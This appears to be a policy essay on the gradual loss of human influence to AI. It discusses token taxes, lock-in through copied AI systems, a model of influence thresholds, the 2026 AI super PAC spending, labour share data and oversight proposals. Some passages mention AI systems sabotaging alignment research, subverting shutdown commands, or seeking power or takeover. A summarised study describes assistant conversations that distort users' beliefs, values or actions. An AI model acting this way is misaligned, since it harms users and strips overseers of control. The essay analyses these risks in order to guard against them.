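Kuwait could hardly function without its foreign workers, yet they cannot vote, and the government can deport those who cause trouble and recruit others. Being needed as a group gives people little political influence if they cannot act together or if the state can replace them one at a time.

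### Armies, taxes and the vote

Serving in large armies may have given ordinary men more political influence than their work did. A government that wanted millions of soldiers had to keep them willing to fight, and it had also armed them. Swedish campaigners demanded “one man, one vote, one rifle”. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after a war in which many of its soldiers had not been allowed to vote.

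Military technology can also take away a group's influence. Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who had excellent swords and trained from childhood. They lost their position in society once conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery could defeat them. Robot soldiers could take influence away from ordinary people in the same way.

The link between conscription and the vote is weak, however. Prussia conscripted men from 1814, but its voting system favoured the rich until 1918. Britain stopped calling up young men in 1960, the United States in 1973 and France in 2001, and none of them took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. Their armies still consisted of citizens who could refuse an unlawful order, so these cases do not show what would happen if machines replaced the remaining soldiers.

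Mass armies seem to have had a clearer effect on taxation. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2012) studied top inheritance tax rates in 19 countries between 1816 and 2000. They found strong evidence that countries taxed the rich more heavily after mobilising for mass warfare, but little evidence that they did so after extending the vote. People who had risked their lives could argue that the rich owed something in return. This supports the view that governments redistribute partly because they need people, and gives some reason to doubt that votes alone would keep governments making payments to citizens.

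Paying taxes may also have given people a claim on government. In early modern England and France, kings who wanted more revenue faced demands for representation from the people they taxed. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found little evidence of this effect in the Middle East, where heavy taxes caused revolts but not democracy. Taxation gives people leverage only if they can refuse to pay, move their wealth or bargain through an assembly.

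### Taxing AI use before it is too late

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, March 2026) proposed a tax on the use of AI. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the number of tokens their models process. Under a 10% token tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to sales to final customers, so a business that used AI to make something else would not pay it. Smaller AI companies would be exempt.

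Governments would collect the token tax where the customer lives. A country without any large AI companies, such as Greece or Argentina, would therefore receive revenue, and an AI company could not avoid the tax by moving its computers to a tax haven. A tax on computation would be easier to check, but it would fall whenever a company made its models more efficient. If a model needed half as much computation to write the same website, the computation tax would halve while the token tax stayed the same.

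Companies would have a reason to report fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the figures in up to three stages. They would first compare the reported numbers with their own logs. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the company's systems. Irwin and colleagues admit that only the audits would work today. They also have no ready solution for companies that run freely available models on their own computers.

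Their political argument is that governments should pass such a tax soon, while they still have reasons to look after citizens. They cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and write that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly well. The error matters because the Gulf monarchies suggest that a state can pay people comfortably for decades while giving them little political power. An early tax might therefore eliminate poverty but do nothing for citizens' decision rights.

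Taxing AI might even weaken citizens' influence over their government. A government that collected enough revenue from AI would have less need for its citizens' work and wages, and oil states became harder to democratise when their governments captured the profits. Like some other remedies, such a tax would shift the burden of protecting people onto the state.

The worry is weaker for a token tax than for most other taxes. Automation would eliminate wages whether or not a government taxed AI, and a government that did nothing might end up too poor to support anyone and even more dependent on AI companies. A token tax also falls on final customers, so a government that let its citizens become destitute would lose the revenue from it.

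But the amounts may be too small to matter. Suppose the couple spend 5,000 of their yearly 70,000 on AI services. A 10% token tax on that spending would bring in 500, less than 1% of what the government pays them. To fund the payment, the government would also have to tax business use of AI or company profits, which would raise far more money but depend much less on the couple. So a tax on AI that raises more revenue would probably do less to make the government depend on ordinary people.

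Irwin and colleagues also weaken their case for acting quickly by proposing to phase in the tax only once AI profits reach transformative levels, to avoid discouraging innovation. By then, AI companies would be much richer and governments might already need citizens less. Parliament could pass the law now and let it take effect later, but companies would then have years to lobby for its repeal before anyone received payments they would want to defend. A low rate that starts immediately would establish a system for collecting the tax and create a group of voters who expect the money. Small countries would probably have to act together, since the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies.

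In the franchise model, a token tax is a transfer, and a later government could stop it. Alaska shows that this can happen even in a working democracy. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to save part of Alaska's oil revenue in a fund, and since 1982 residents have received a yearly dividend from its earnings. When oil income fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that he could, because the constitution protected the fund but not the payments. Alaskans could at least vote for candidates who promised to restore the money. A country that taxes AI early could, unlike Alaska, write the payments into its constitution and require a referendum to change them. That would make the payments harder to stop, as long as there were still people willing and able to enforce court rulings and election results.

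## Whether lost influence can be recovered

Alaskans could still vote after the state cut their dividend, but people who had lost all influence over government would need another way to regain it. Whether they would find one matters a lot, because a recovery rate of 5% a year cut the expected loss by two thirds in the two-state model. Some critics of gradual disempowerment think people would fight back long before they lost everything. Others think AI could make the loss permanent in a way that no earlier technology could.

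### Why people might push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argued that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, companies use economic power to gain political power, but hardly anybody who loses a job joins a movement that changes the law. Jedlička thinks this makes people look like onlookers, and that a real society would have a lot of conflict.

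One missing element is how people interpret what is happening. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers may turn against AI because they believe it caused their layoffs, even if the real cause was bad management. A forecast of disempowerment could turn out wrong because enough people believed it and acted to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

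People also organise. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. The indirect effects may have lasted longer. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places more exposed to the Swing Riots gave more support to politicians who wanted to extend the vote. Workers displaced by AI may find it easier to organise than farm labourers did, since many are skilled professionals. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on the use of AI.

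People may not lose influence at the same speed everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, so people in one region might keep influence that people in another had lost. Those who kept it could then serve as an example or put pressure on other governments.

Jedlička is right that these scenarios should include resistance, but the criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider a public backlash and doubt that it would succeed. Jedlička's paper does not estimate how strong resistance would be, and some of its points suggest that resistance could fail. People whose livelihoods depend on AI would organise to defend it, and a government that crushed a revolt might be more secure for decades.

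Davidson gives a different reason for optimism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that a slow harm is easier to deal with than an AI takeover or a coup, because people can study it as it appears and use advanced AI to help them respond. By the time people notice a takeover or a coup, it may be too late to respond, and a powerful opponent will be working against them. Davidson concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

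Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long enough to cause a gradual loss of human influence, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years while that loss unfolded. Reasonably trustworthy systems would make AI more trustworthy still. Otherwise, they might sabotage the work, and people would then face the more familiar danger of power-seeking AI. Davidson admits that AI might instead neither sabotage the research nor try very hard to help.

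The argument for waiting depends on people noticing the harm while they can still do something about it. Jedlička cites the discouraging precedent of fossil fuels, whose danger became clear only after economies had come to depend on them. Gradual disempowerment could be harder to notice than a warming climate, since household incomes might rise for decades while people's influence fell.

### Why a loss could be permanent

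Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, successors had different goals, officials stopped obeying or foreign armies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove most of these causes. "Lock-in" here means a set of goals or rules stays in force for an extremely long time, whatever later generations think of it.

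The argument that lost influence may be unrecoverable starts from the fact that computers can copy information perfectly. A regime could store its goals, or whole AI systems that understood those goals, in many places. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. The method fails only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance of failure is about 0.001%. Human institutions lack a comparable safeguard because a founder's successors can always reinterpret the founder's wishes. AI officials could consult a faithful copy of the founder's intentions whenever a new question came up.

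The regime would also need to carry out those goals. If AI systems did the work of police, soldiers and administrators, the regime could regularly compare them with the original versions and replace any that had drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Their conclusion is about what is possible, not how likely governments are to agree to set up such an institution. A regime that controlled only one country would still have to worry about the others.

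In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill considers whether events in this century could shape the very long run. Path dependence means that early choices limit later ones. MacAskill argues that the effects of most past decisions faded because people died, values drifted and new technologies upset the balance of power. Each of these could stop, so today's choices could have more lasting effects than many people expect. Rulers might live indefinitely, or choose the values of their successors. If technology eventually reached a plateau, fewer new inventions would be available to help a challenger.

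Jedlička also considers path dependence important, but mainly to explain why countries would follow different paths. The British Parliament settled a dispute over railway gauges in 1846, and most British trains still run on the width it chose. Nobody forbids a different width today, but rebuilding the network would cost far too much. A country that had rebuilt its courts, army and tax office around AI could find the change similarly hard to undo, even if no one had wanted it to be permanent.

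Ordinary path dependence makes changing course difficult, but people can still choose to do it. AI that enforced rules without human consent could take away that choice. Suppose a council sets up an automated police force that obeys only laws passed under the current constitution, and the constitution allows no amendments. Sixty years later, everyone in the country wants to change the constitution. If the police were human, everyone could agree to ignore the old rule, but the automated force would keep enforcing it.

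Rulers would have to be very confident, or very frightened of their successors, to bind themselves in this way. Most would surely prefer machines that obeyed whoever was in charge, and a future ruler could then give power back. So the most extreme form of lock-in happens only if somebody chooses it, while a weaker form requires only a series of rulers who control the machines and do not want to share power.

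### How both sides could be right

People might recover easily from a moderate loss of influence and not at all from a severe one. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Let *x* be the influence that ordinary people have, from 0 for none to 1 for full control. In a year it changes by

0.2*x*(1 − *x*) − *e*.

The first term is the influence people win back by using what they already have, for example by voting or striking. It is small when *x* is near 0, because they have little influence to use, and when *x* is near 1, because they have little left to win back. The second term, *e*, is the influence they lose each year as AI replaces them.

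Suppose *e* is 0.03. At *x* = 0.5, people win back 0.05 a year and lose 0.03, so their influence grows. At *x* = 0.9, they win back only 0.018, so their influence shrinks. It settles near 0.82, where gains and losses are equal. Gains and losses are also equal near 0.18, but below that level people win back less than they lose, so their influence falls to zero. If *e* is above 0.05, people always lose more than they can win back, so no stable level exists.

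The table starts from a society at 0.82. Pressure from AI doubles to 0.06 for some years and then returns to 0.03.

| Years before the pressure eases | Influence at that point | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.51 | Recovers to 0.75 in 16 years |
| 30 | 0.41 | Recovers to 0.75 in 22 years |
| 40 | 0.25 | Recovers to 0.75 in 33 years |
| 45 | 0.10 | Falls to zero in about 6 years |

After 45 years, returning to the old level of pressure would not be enough for people's influence to recover, because a weak society cannot withstand pressure that a strong one could withstand indefinitely. Influence would begin to rise again only if *e* fell below about 0.019. After 47 years, influence reaches zero, and even removing all the pressure would not bring it back.

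In this model, Davidson's advice to respond as the harm appears would work well for about 40 years and then fail. People would have no obvious way to tell whether that point had passed, because nothing dramatic happens when it does.

Automated enforcement would weaken people's ability to fight back. If it halved the 0.2 to 0.1, people could win back at most 0.025 a year. A pressure of 0.03, which they could withstand before, would then remove all their influence. The effective resistance Jedlička expects would mean a number above 0.2.

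Nobody has measured these quantities, and a single number is a very crude summary of a society's influence. The model also leaves out chance events, such as a war, a split among rulers or a change of policy abroad, that could bring a society back over the threshold. A society that never recovers its influence in the model might therefore still recover it after a long time in reality.

### What people could still withhold

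Historical cases can suggest why some groups recovered lost influence and others did not, although they cannot be used to determine the value of *e*. Poland under communism and the Chagos Islands are a useful comparison because the Polish government badly needed its people's work, while the British government did not need the islanders.

In August 1980, Polish strikers won the right to form Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had about ten million members. The government imposed martial law in December 1981, arrested the leaders and banned the union. Soldiers and police mostly obeyed, and at the Wujek coal mine they killed nine miners. But the government still needed people to dig coal and build ships, and force did not make them work well. After two more waves of strikes in 1988, with the economy in deep trouble, the government agreed to talks. Solidarity regained its legal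 status less than eight years after losing it, and in June 1989 it won 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate and all the seats it was allowed to contest in the lower house.

Britain removed the entire population of the Chagos Islands, some 1,500 to 2,000 people, between 1968 and 1973 to make way for an American military base. The islanders had worked on coconut plantations, which the British government bought and closed. The base recruited its civilian workers elsewhere, so the islanders could not exert pressure by refusing to work. They went to court, and in 2000 the High Court in London ruled that the ban on their return was unlawful. In 2004, ministers used a royal power to ban them again without a vote in Parliament. The country's highest court upheld the new ban in 2008 by three judges to two. As of 2025, the islanders had not been able to resettle.

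Differences other than leverage might also explain the two outcomes. Poland had almost 38 million people, while the islanders were few, poor and scattered. Soviet troops had crushed reform in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not send them into Poland. Even so, both cases fit the idea that legal rights are much harder to recover for people whose cooperation nobody needs. They also suggest that automating only the police would not be enough to protect a government from popular pressure. Poland's rulers had forces that obeyed them but still had to negotiate, because they needed the miners and could not automate their work.

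### Resistance in the 2026 elections

American politics in 2026 offered an early test of whether people would resist. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the midterm elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

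The industry was divided. Leading the Future, whose main donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

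After that, the networks mostly stayed out of contested general-election races. Shortly before the November election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. The most the industry spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points.

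Win rates are a poor guide to what super PAC money achieves because, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, super PACs can raise them by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. The main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White also points out that these groups get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, which may still make some members of Congress cautious.

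AI does not explain all of the midterm results. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, and many Republicans backed by AI money would probably have lost anyway. Local ballot measures are better evidence because they asked about data centres directly. Voters supported restrictions or bans in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Five Ohio communities approved outright bans, and four others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

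Many of these voters were worried about water, noise and electricity bills, and may never have thought about disempowerment. Their votes still mattered because AI companies need land and electricity, which gives residents something to withhold even if the companies don't need their work. One town has limited leverage because a developer can build in the next county, but a whole state has more. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, the newly elected governor had called for a moratorium, and the newly elected senator had called for an end to a sales tax exemption projected to cost $3.3 billion.

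These elections are good evidence against the idea that people will watch passively. They are much weaker evidence about whether people can recover lost influence, because Americans in 2026 still had jobs, paid taxes and served in the army, and so had most of the influence they might later need to regain.

### Proposals for national law

Voters have had less effect on federal law so far. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced systems until a new federal agency had set rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This broad definition might include models that companies already sell.

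Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The new Democratic majorities may improve its chances in 2027, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

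In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a less drastic plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testers, some working inside the company. The government could block dangerous training runs. A company whose new model was much stronger than the last would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

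Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. This is when an industry gets regulators to serve its own interests, for instance through rules that large firms can afford and new rivals can't. Critics on the left had raised a similar objection to Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

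The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Risk assessments cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they do favour Anthropic over newcomers. A compulsory wait would hold back the leading company most, and in late 2026 that was often Anthropic. A power to block training would constrain companies only if they had no say in choosing the officials who used it. An industry that wrote its own rules could satisfy the public for years while keeping control of the technology, so regulatory capture threatens the public's influence as well as fair competition.

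### Whether losing work leads people to resist

Jedlička's argument depends partly on displaced workers becoming politically active. Jacobs's *What is Work For?* (2026) provides some evidence from a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs works both there and at Oxford.

People who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about its effect on politics. The link was stronger among workers who valued their jobs for purpose, companionship or status than among those who worked mainly for pay. In Britain, people who expected such damage were also more likely to think the political and economic system was "rigged".

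Those who thought AI would replace their own job tended to be slightly less negative about its political effects. Jacobs suggests this is because many of them expected AI to be good for jobs in their industry overall. There was also no significant link between expecting to lose one's job and planning to vote for a right-wing or populist party. These findings support Jedlička's view that interpretation matters, but they also mean that displacement will not automatically produce a movement, since people may have to see a shared threat before they resist.

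In the same survey, one fifth of workers said they would keep their jobs even if offered 120% of their salary to stop. Government compensation might therefore leave many people dissatisfied, which could sustain resistance. But the offer was hypothetical, and a real one would be harder to turn down. Jacobs also stresses that the findings are correlations. Pessimistic people might expect the worst of both AI and politics. People who have lost their jobs may also behave quite differently from people guessing how they would react.

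### Policies that could make recovery more likely

Policies can make a loss of influence less likely or easier to reverse. Most oversight mandates, meaning laws that require people to supervise AI, do more to prevent a loss than to help reverse one. In Amodei's plan, testers and officials act before a dangerous model exists. That could prevent a great deal of harm, but it would not help people who had already lost control of their government.

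A mandate raises the recovery rate if it preserves people's ability to stop an AI system that is already in use. The Sanders and Casar bill would have an agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Being able to shut a system down is useful only if people could then do its work. A government could require courts and tax offices to run without AI for a few days each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators. A rule that a human must sign every decision would help far less, because the signer would end up approving everything, like a manager with two hundred requests.

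Competition policy could help people regain influence they have lost to concentrated power. The break-up of Standard Oil is an encouraging example, though it was slow. If several companies supply AI to the police and the army, none of them can easily seize the state, and an opposition party can buy its AI from a different supplier. Regulators would have to act before one company became indispensable, because no government would break up the only firm that could run its defences.

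Competition does little, however, to make companies need people's work. Ten automated firms have no more use for people who lost their jobs than one does. So competition policy probably makes lost influence easier to recover when a few people have taken power, but helps much less when everyone has lost it together.

AI delegates are a more speculative idea. Davidson thinks many oversight problems could be solved if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. A delegate might read draft laws, warn its owner about harmful ones and negotiate with other people's delegates. Delegates would be most useful when many people each lose a little. Suppose a new rule costs a million people $20 each and earns one company $15 million. Their combined loss is $20 million, but few would spend an evening fighting over $20. If delegates could organise the opposition for 10 cents a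 person, the campaign would cost $100,000.

In the threshold model, delegates would raise the rate at which people win influence back. If they raised that rate's coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3, with *e* still at 0.03, the level below which influence collapses would fall from 0.18 to 0.11. Oversight that cut *e* to 0.02 instead would have the same effect. Either policy would let a society at 0.15 recover, but not one at 0.05.

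Delegates have two serious weaknesses. They can tell people when to strike, but they can't make anyone need those people's work. They also have to be loyal to their users, and a government or company that supplied them could quietly weaken their advice when it mattered most. Users could guard against this by comparing delegates from several suppliers, so delegates and competition policy would work better together.

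Expiry dates might raise the recovery rate more directly than any of these measures. Parliament could let AI run part of the justice system for ten years, after which the AI's authority would lapse unless voters renewed it. Keeping the system would then require a majority, so people who wanted to take power back would only have to block the renewal. The AI would have to be built to stop on that date, and the country would need enough trained judges and clerks to take over. Without them, voters would probably renew the system every time, however much they disliked it.

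## Whether human influence is already falling

Countries need such policies more urgently if people have already begun to lose influence. Governments publish detailed statistics on income and spending but hardly any on who has the right to make decisions, so most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect.

### What workers earn and consumers spend

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP at about 60% and consumer spending at about 70%. The official labour share is now much lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Consumer spending has barely changed, from 67.7% of GDP in mid-2024 (FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, 2024) to 67.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on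 consumer spending?*, 2026).

The 60% comes from an international database that covers the whole economy, while the Bureau's figure covers businesses outside farming. The seven-point gap between them therefore does not mean that workers lost that much of national income in two years. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the Bureau's series had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the gap existed before the paper came out. The Bureau's series recently fell by one point, from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.7% in the third.

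Kulveit and colleagues also called the labour share remarkably stable for over a century. The Bureau's series doesn't support that for recent decades, since the share averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 55.5% from the start of 2020, according to S&P Global (2026).

Another official measure takes only employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) says 2026 could be the only year since 1929 with a share below half.

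The labour share tracks how concentrated income is, but it is a poor measure of welfare. In the year to the third quarter, average hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation while output per hour rose by 2.4%, so labour's share shrank even though the average worker became slightly better off.

The consumer share of GDP roughly tracks how much firms need households as customers, but it is a weaker guide to households' influence on governments. In 1944, rationing and war spending pushed consumer spending below half of American GDP, yet the government had rarely needed its citizens more. The share also includes medical care that public programmes pay for, which patients do not fully choose.

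### How much of the fall AI explains

AI probably explains very little of the long decline in the US labour share of national income, because most of it came too early. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a November speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low, Fed's Barr says* (2026).

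*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, compares the fall in the labour share since the pandemic with earlier business cycles. It finds that the fall resembles the pattern around recessions in the 1980s and 1990s, when the share rose during the downturn and fell during the recovery. It also finds that the fall happened within industries, and not because business moved to industries that employ fewer people. This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, since a firm that replaced its staff with AI would lower the labour share within its own industry. But this part of the analysis stops in 2024, when AI agents could do much less paid work than they can now.

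Tariffs may account for some of the recent fall in the labour share. Suppose a firm sells goods for 100 and pays its workers 56. The government adds a tariff of 3, which the firm passes on to its customers. The official calculation now divides 56 by 103, so the labour share drops from 56% to 54.4%, although workers and owners each receive the same amount as before. Joel Prakken's *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) excludes such taxes. On this measure, the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022 and has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

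Prakken expects AI agents to lower the labour share eventually, which makes his finding more credible, but his data end in the first quarter of 2026. Barr said the labour share fell particularly steeply over the past year. He said that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the decline, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

Evidence on jobs is also mixed. A review from the think tank Brookings describes one study of payroll records in which employment in occupations exposed to AI fell among young workers but hardly changed among older ones. Another study, using a smaller public survey, found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than in others. A third found a larger drop in job advertisements for exposed occupations, but the drop began in 2022, when few firms could have been using generative AI.

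Barr named three explanations that researchers offer for the lower labour share: technology that reduces demand for workers, the concentration of industries in fewer, larger companies, and weaker bargaining power. If weaker bargaining power is the cause, some American workers lost influence years before AI could have replaced them, and their share of income fell as a result.

### Concentration in the AI industry

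Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The shares below are estimates for 2025. The language model shares come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. The chip manufacturing shares come from the research firm TrendForce, and the cloud computing shares come from Synergy Research Group.

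| Market | Largest firms | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Business spending on language models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | At least 2,770 |
| Manufacturing chips for other companies | TSMC 71% | Above 5,000 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | At least 1,410 |

The AI industry is most concentrated in chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies buy, TSMC makes them in factories that are mostly in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. The market for language models is also concentrated, but its leader can be overtaken. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI had 50% of the market in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%.

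Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and rent it computers. The index treats these companies as independent, so it understates how concentrated the AI industry is.

Market shares measure concentration among sellers and, indirectly, their power over customers, but they are weak evidence of who can overrule these companies. If a government can still block mergers or break up a firm, the public has more influence over a monopoly than it would have over ten companies that no government could regulate.

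### How much paid work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to complete, such as animations, architectural drawings and simple video games. Reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

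An invented example shows why this increase could change how clients behave. A freelancer charges 600 for a project. Having AI attempt it costs 20, and checking the result costs another 100. If the result isn't good enough, the client hires the freelancer. With a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first costs 705 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it costs 472. The client saves money once AI succeeds on more than a fifth of projects, and the best systems passed that level within about a year.

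The index measures what AI could do, not how many people it has replaced or what those people can still decide. It leaves out physical work, most jobs that depend on a team, and projects that need a lot of discussion with the client. A designer who loses half her clients has lost income and some bargaining power, but she can still vote. People could also lose a lot of influence while the score stayed low, for instance if a ruler automated only the police.

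The score is more useful as an early warning about one decision right, the ability to refuse work. A freelancer who knows the client could use AI instead may accept 450 rather than 600, even if the client never tries it. Bargaining power can therefore weaken before any statistic on job losses changes.

### Whether supervisors keep real authority

In companies that have adopted AI, many people now oversee work they used to do. In April 2026, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported on a study of more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). The researchers found no consistent change in the skills these jobs required.

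These supervisors have at least some formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, but a description of their duties is not enough to show whether they also have real authority.

Counting how often supervisors overrule an AI system would not show whether human influence is falling. Suppose a system decides 500 insurance claims and gets 20 of them wrong. One supervisor reads carefully and overrules 15 of the wrong decisions. Another has no time to read and overrules 15 decisions at random, catching fewer than one error on average. Both overrule 3% of decisions, but only the first has real control over the outcome. A company could tell them apart by planting errors and counting how many each supervisor catches.

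Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi gave two reasons in August 2026 to expect people to get worse at supervising AI agents. People who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly may pay less attention, and people who rarely do the work themselves may forget how. Their position paper identifies a risk but doesn't show that supervisors at the MIT companies have lost control. If those supervisors still catch serious mistakes, the change might have given them more influence, though the clerks who no longer work there would have none. Losing one of ten supervisors would hurt a firm more than losing one of 200 clerks.

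### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 study of AI assistants, looked for a more personal loss of influence. Its researchers used automated tools to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and find those that could lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a conversation alone seldom shows what the user did afterwards.

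| What the conversation could distort | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|
| The user's beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| The user's value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| The user's actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives are plotting against them, or write a whole message to a partner that the user then sends unchanged. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Problems arose most often when people asked about relationships and other personal matters.

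Users tended to rate the worrying conversations higher than others. Ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, and some of these users expressed regret. But users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversations highly. Satisfaction scores measure welfare, and can therefore miss a loss of control over one's own beliefs.

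Disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the conversations with Claude that users rated. The researchers could not determine why. People might have trusted Claude more, brought it more personal problems or changed which conversations they rated.

The study covers one company's product and relies on AI classification. Two of its four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the low rates they report hardly exaggerate the danger. Their measure is closest to Sen's idea of agency and does not directly capture decision rights, since a user who accepts bad advice can still ask someone else tomorrow. A loss of agency would matter more for politics if millions of voters got their opinions from the same few systems.

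### What experts expect by 2030

Researchers can also ask specialists, though this yields forecasts rather than observations. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. They ran a three-round Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own.

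Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, averaging 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the order means little. Experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no extra measures against AI risks (95% confidence interval about 12% to 25%). When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% selected it, which placed it second. Loss of human agency, which the study treats as a separate risk, was not in the top five on either list.

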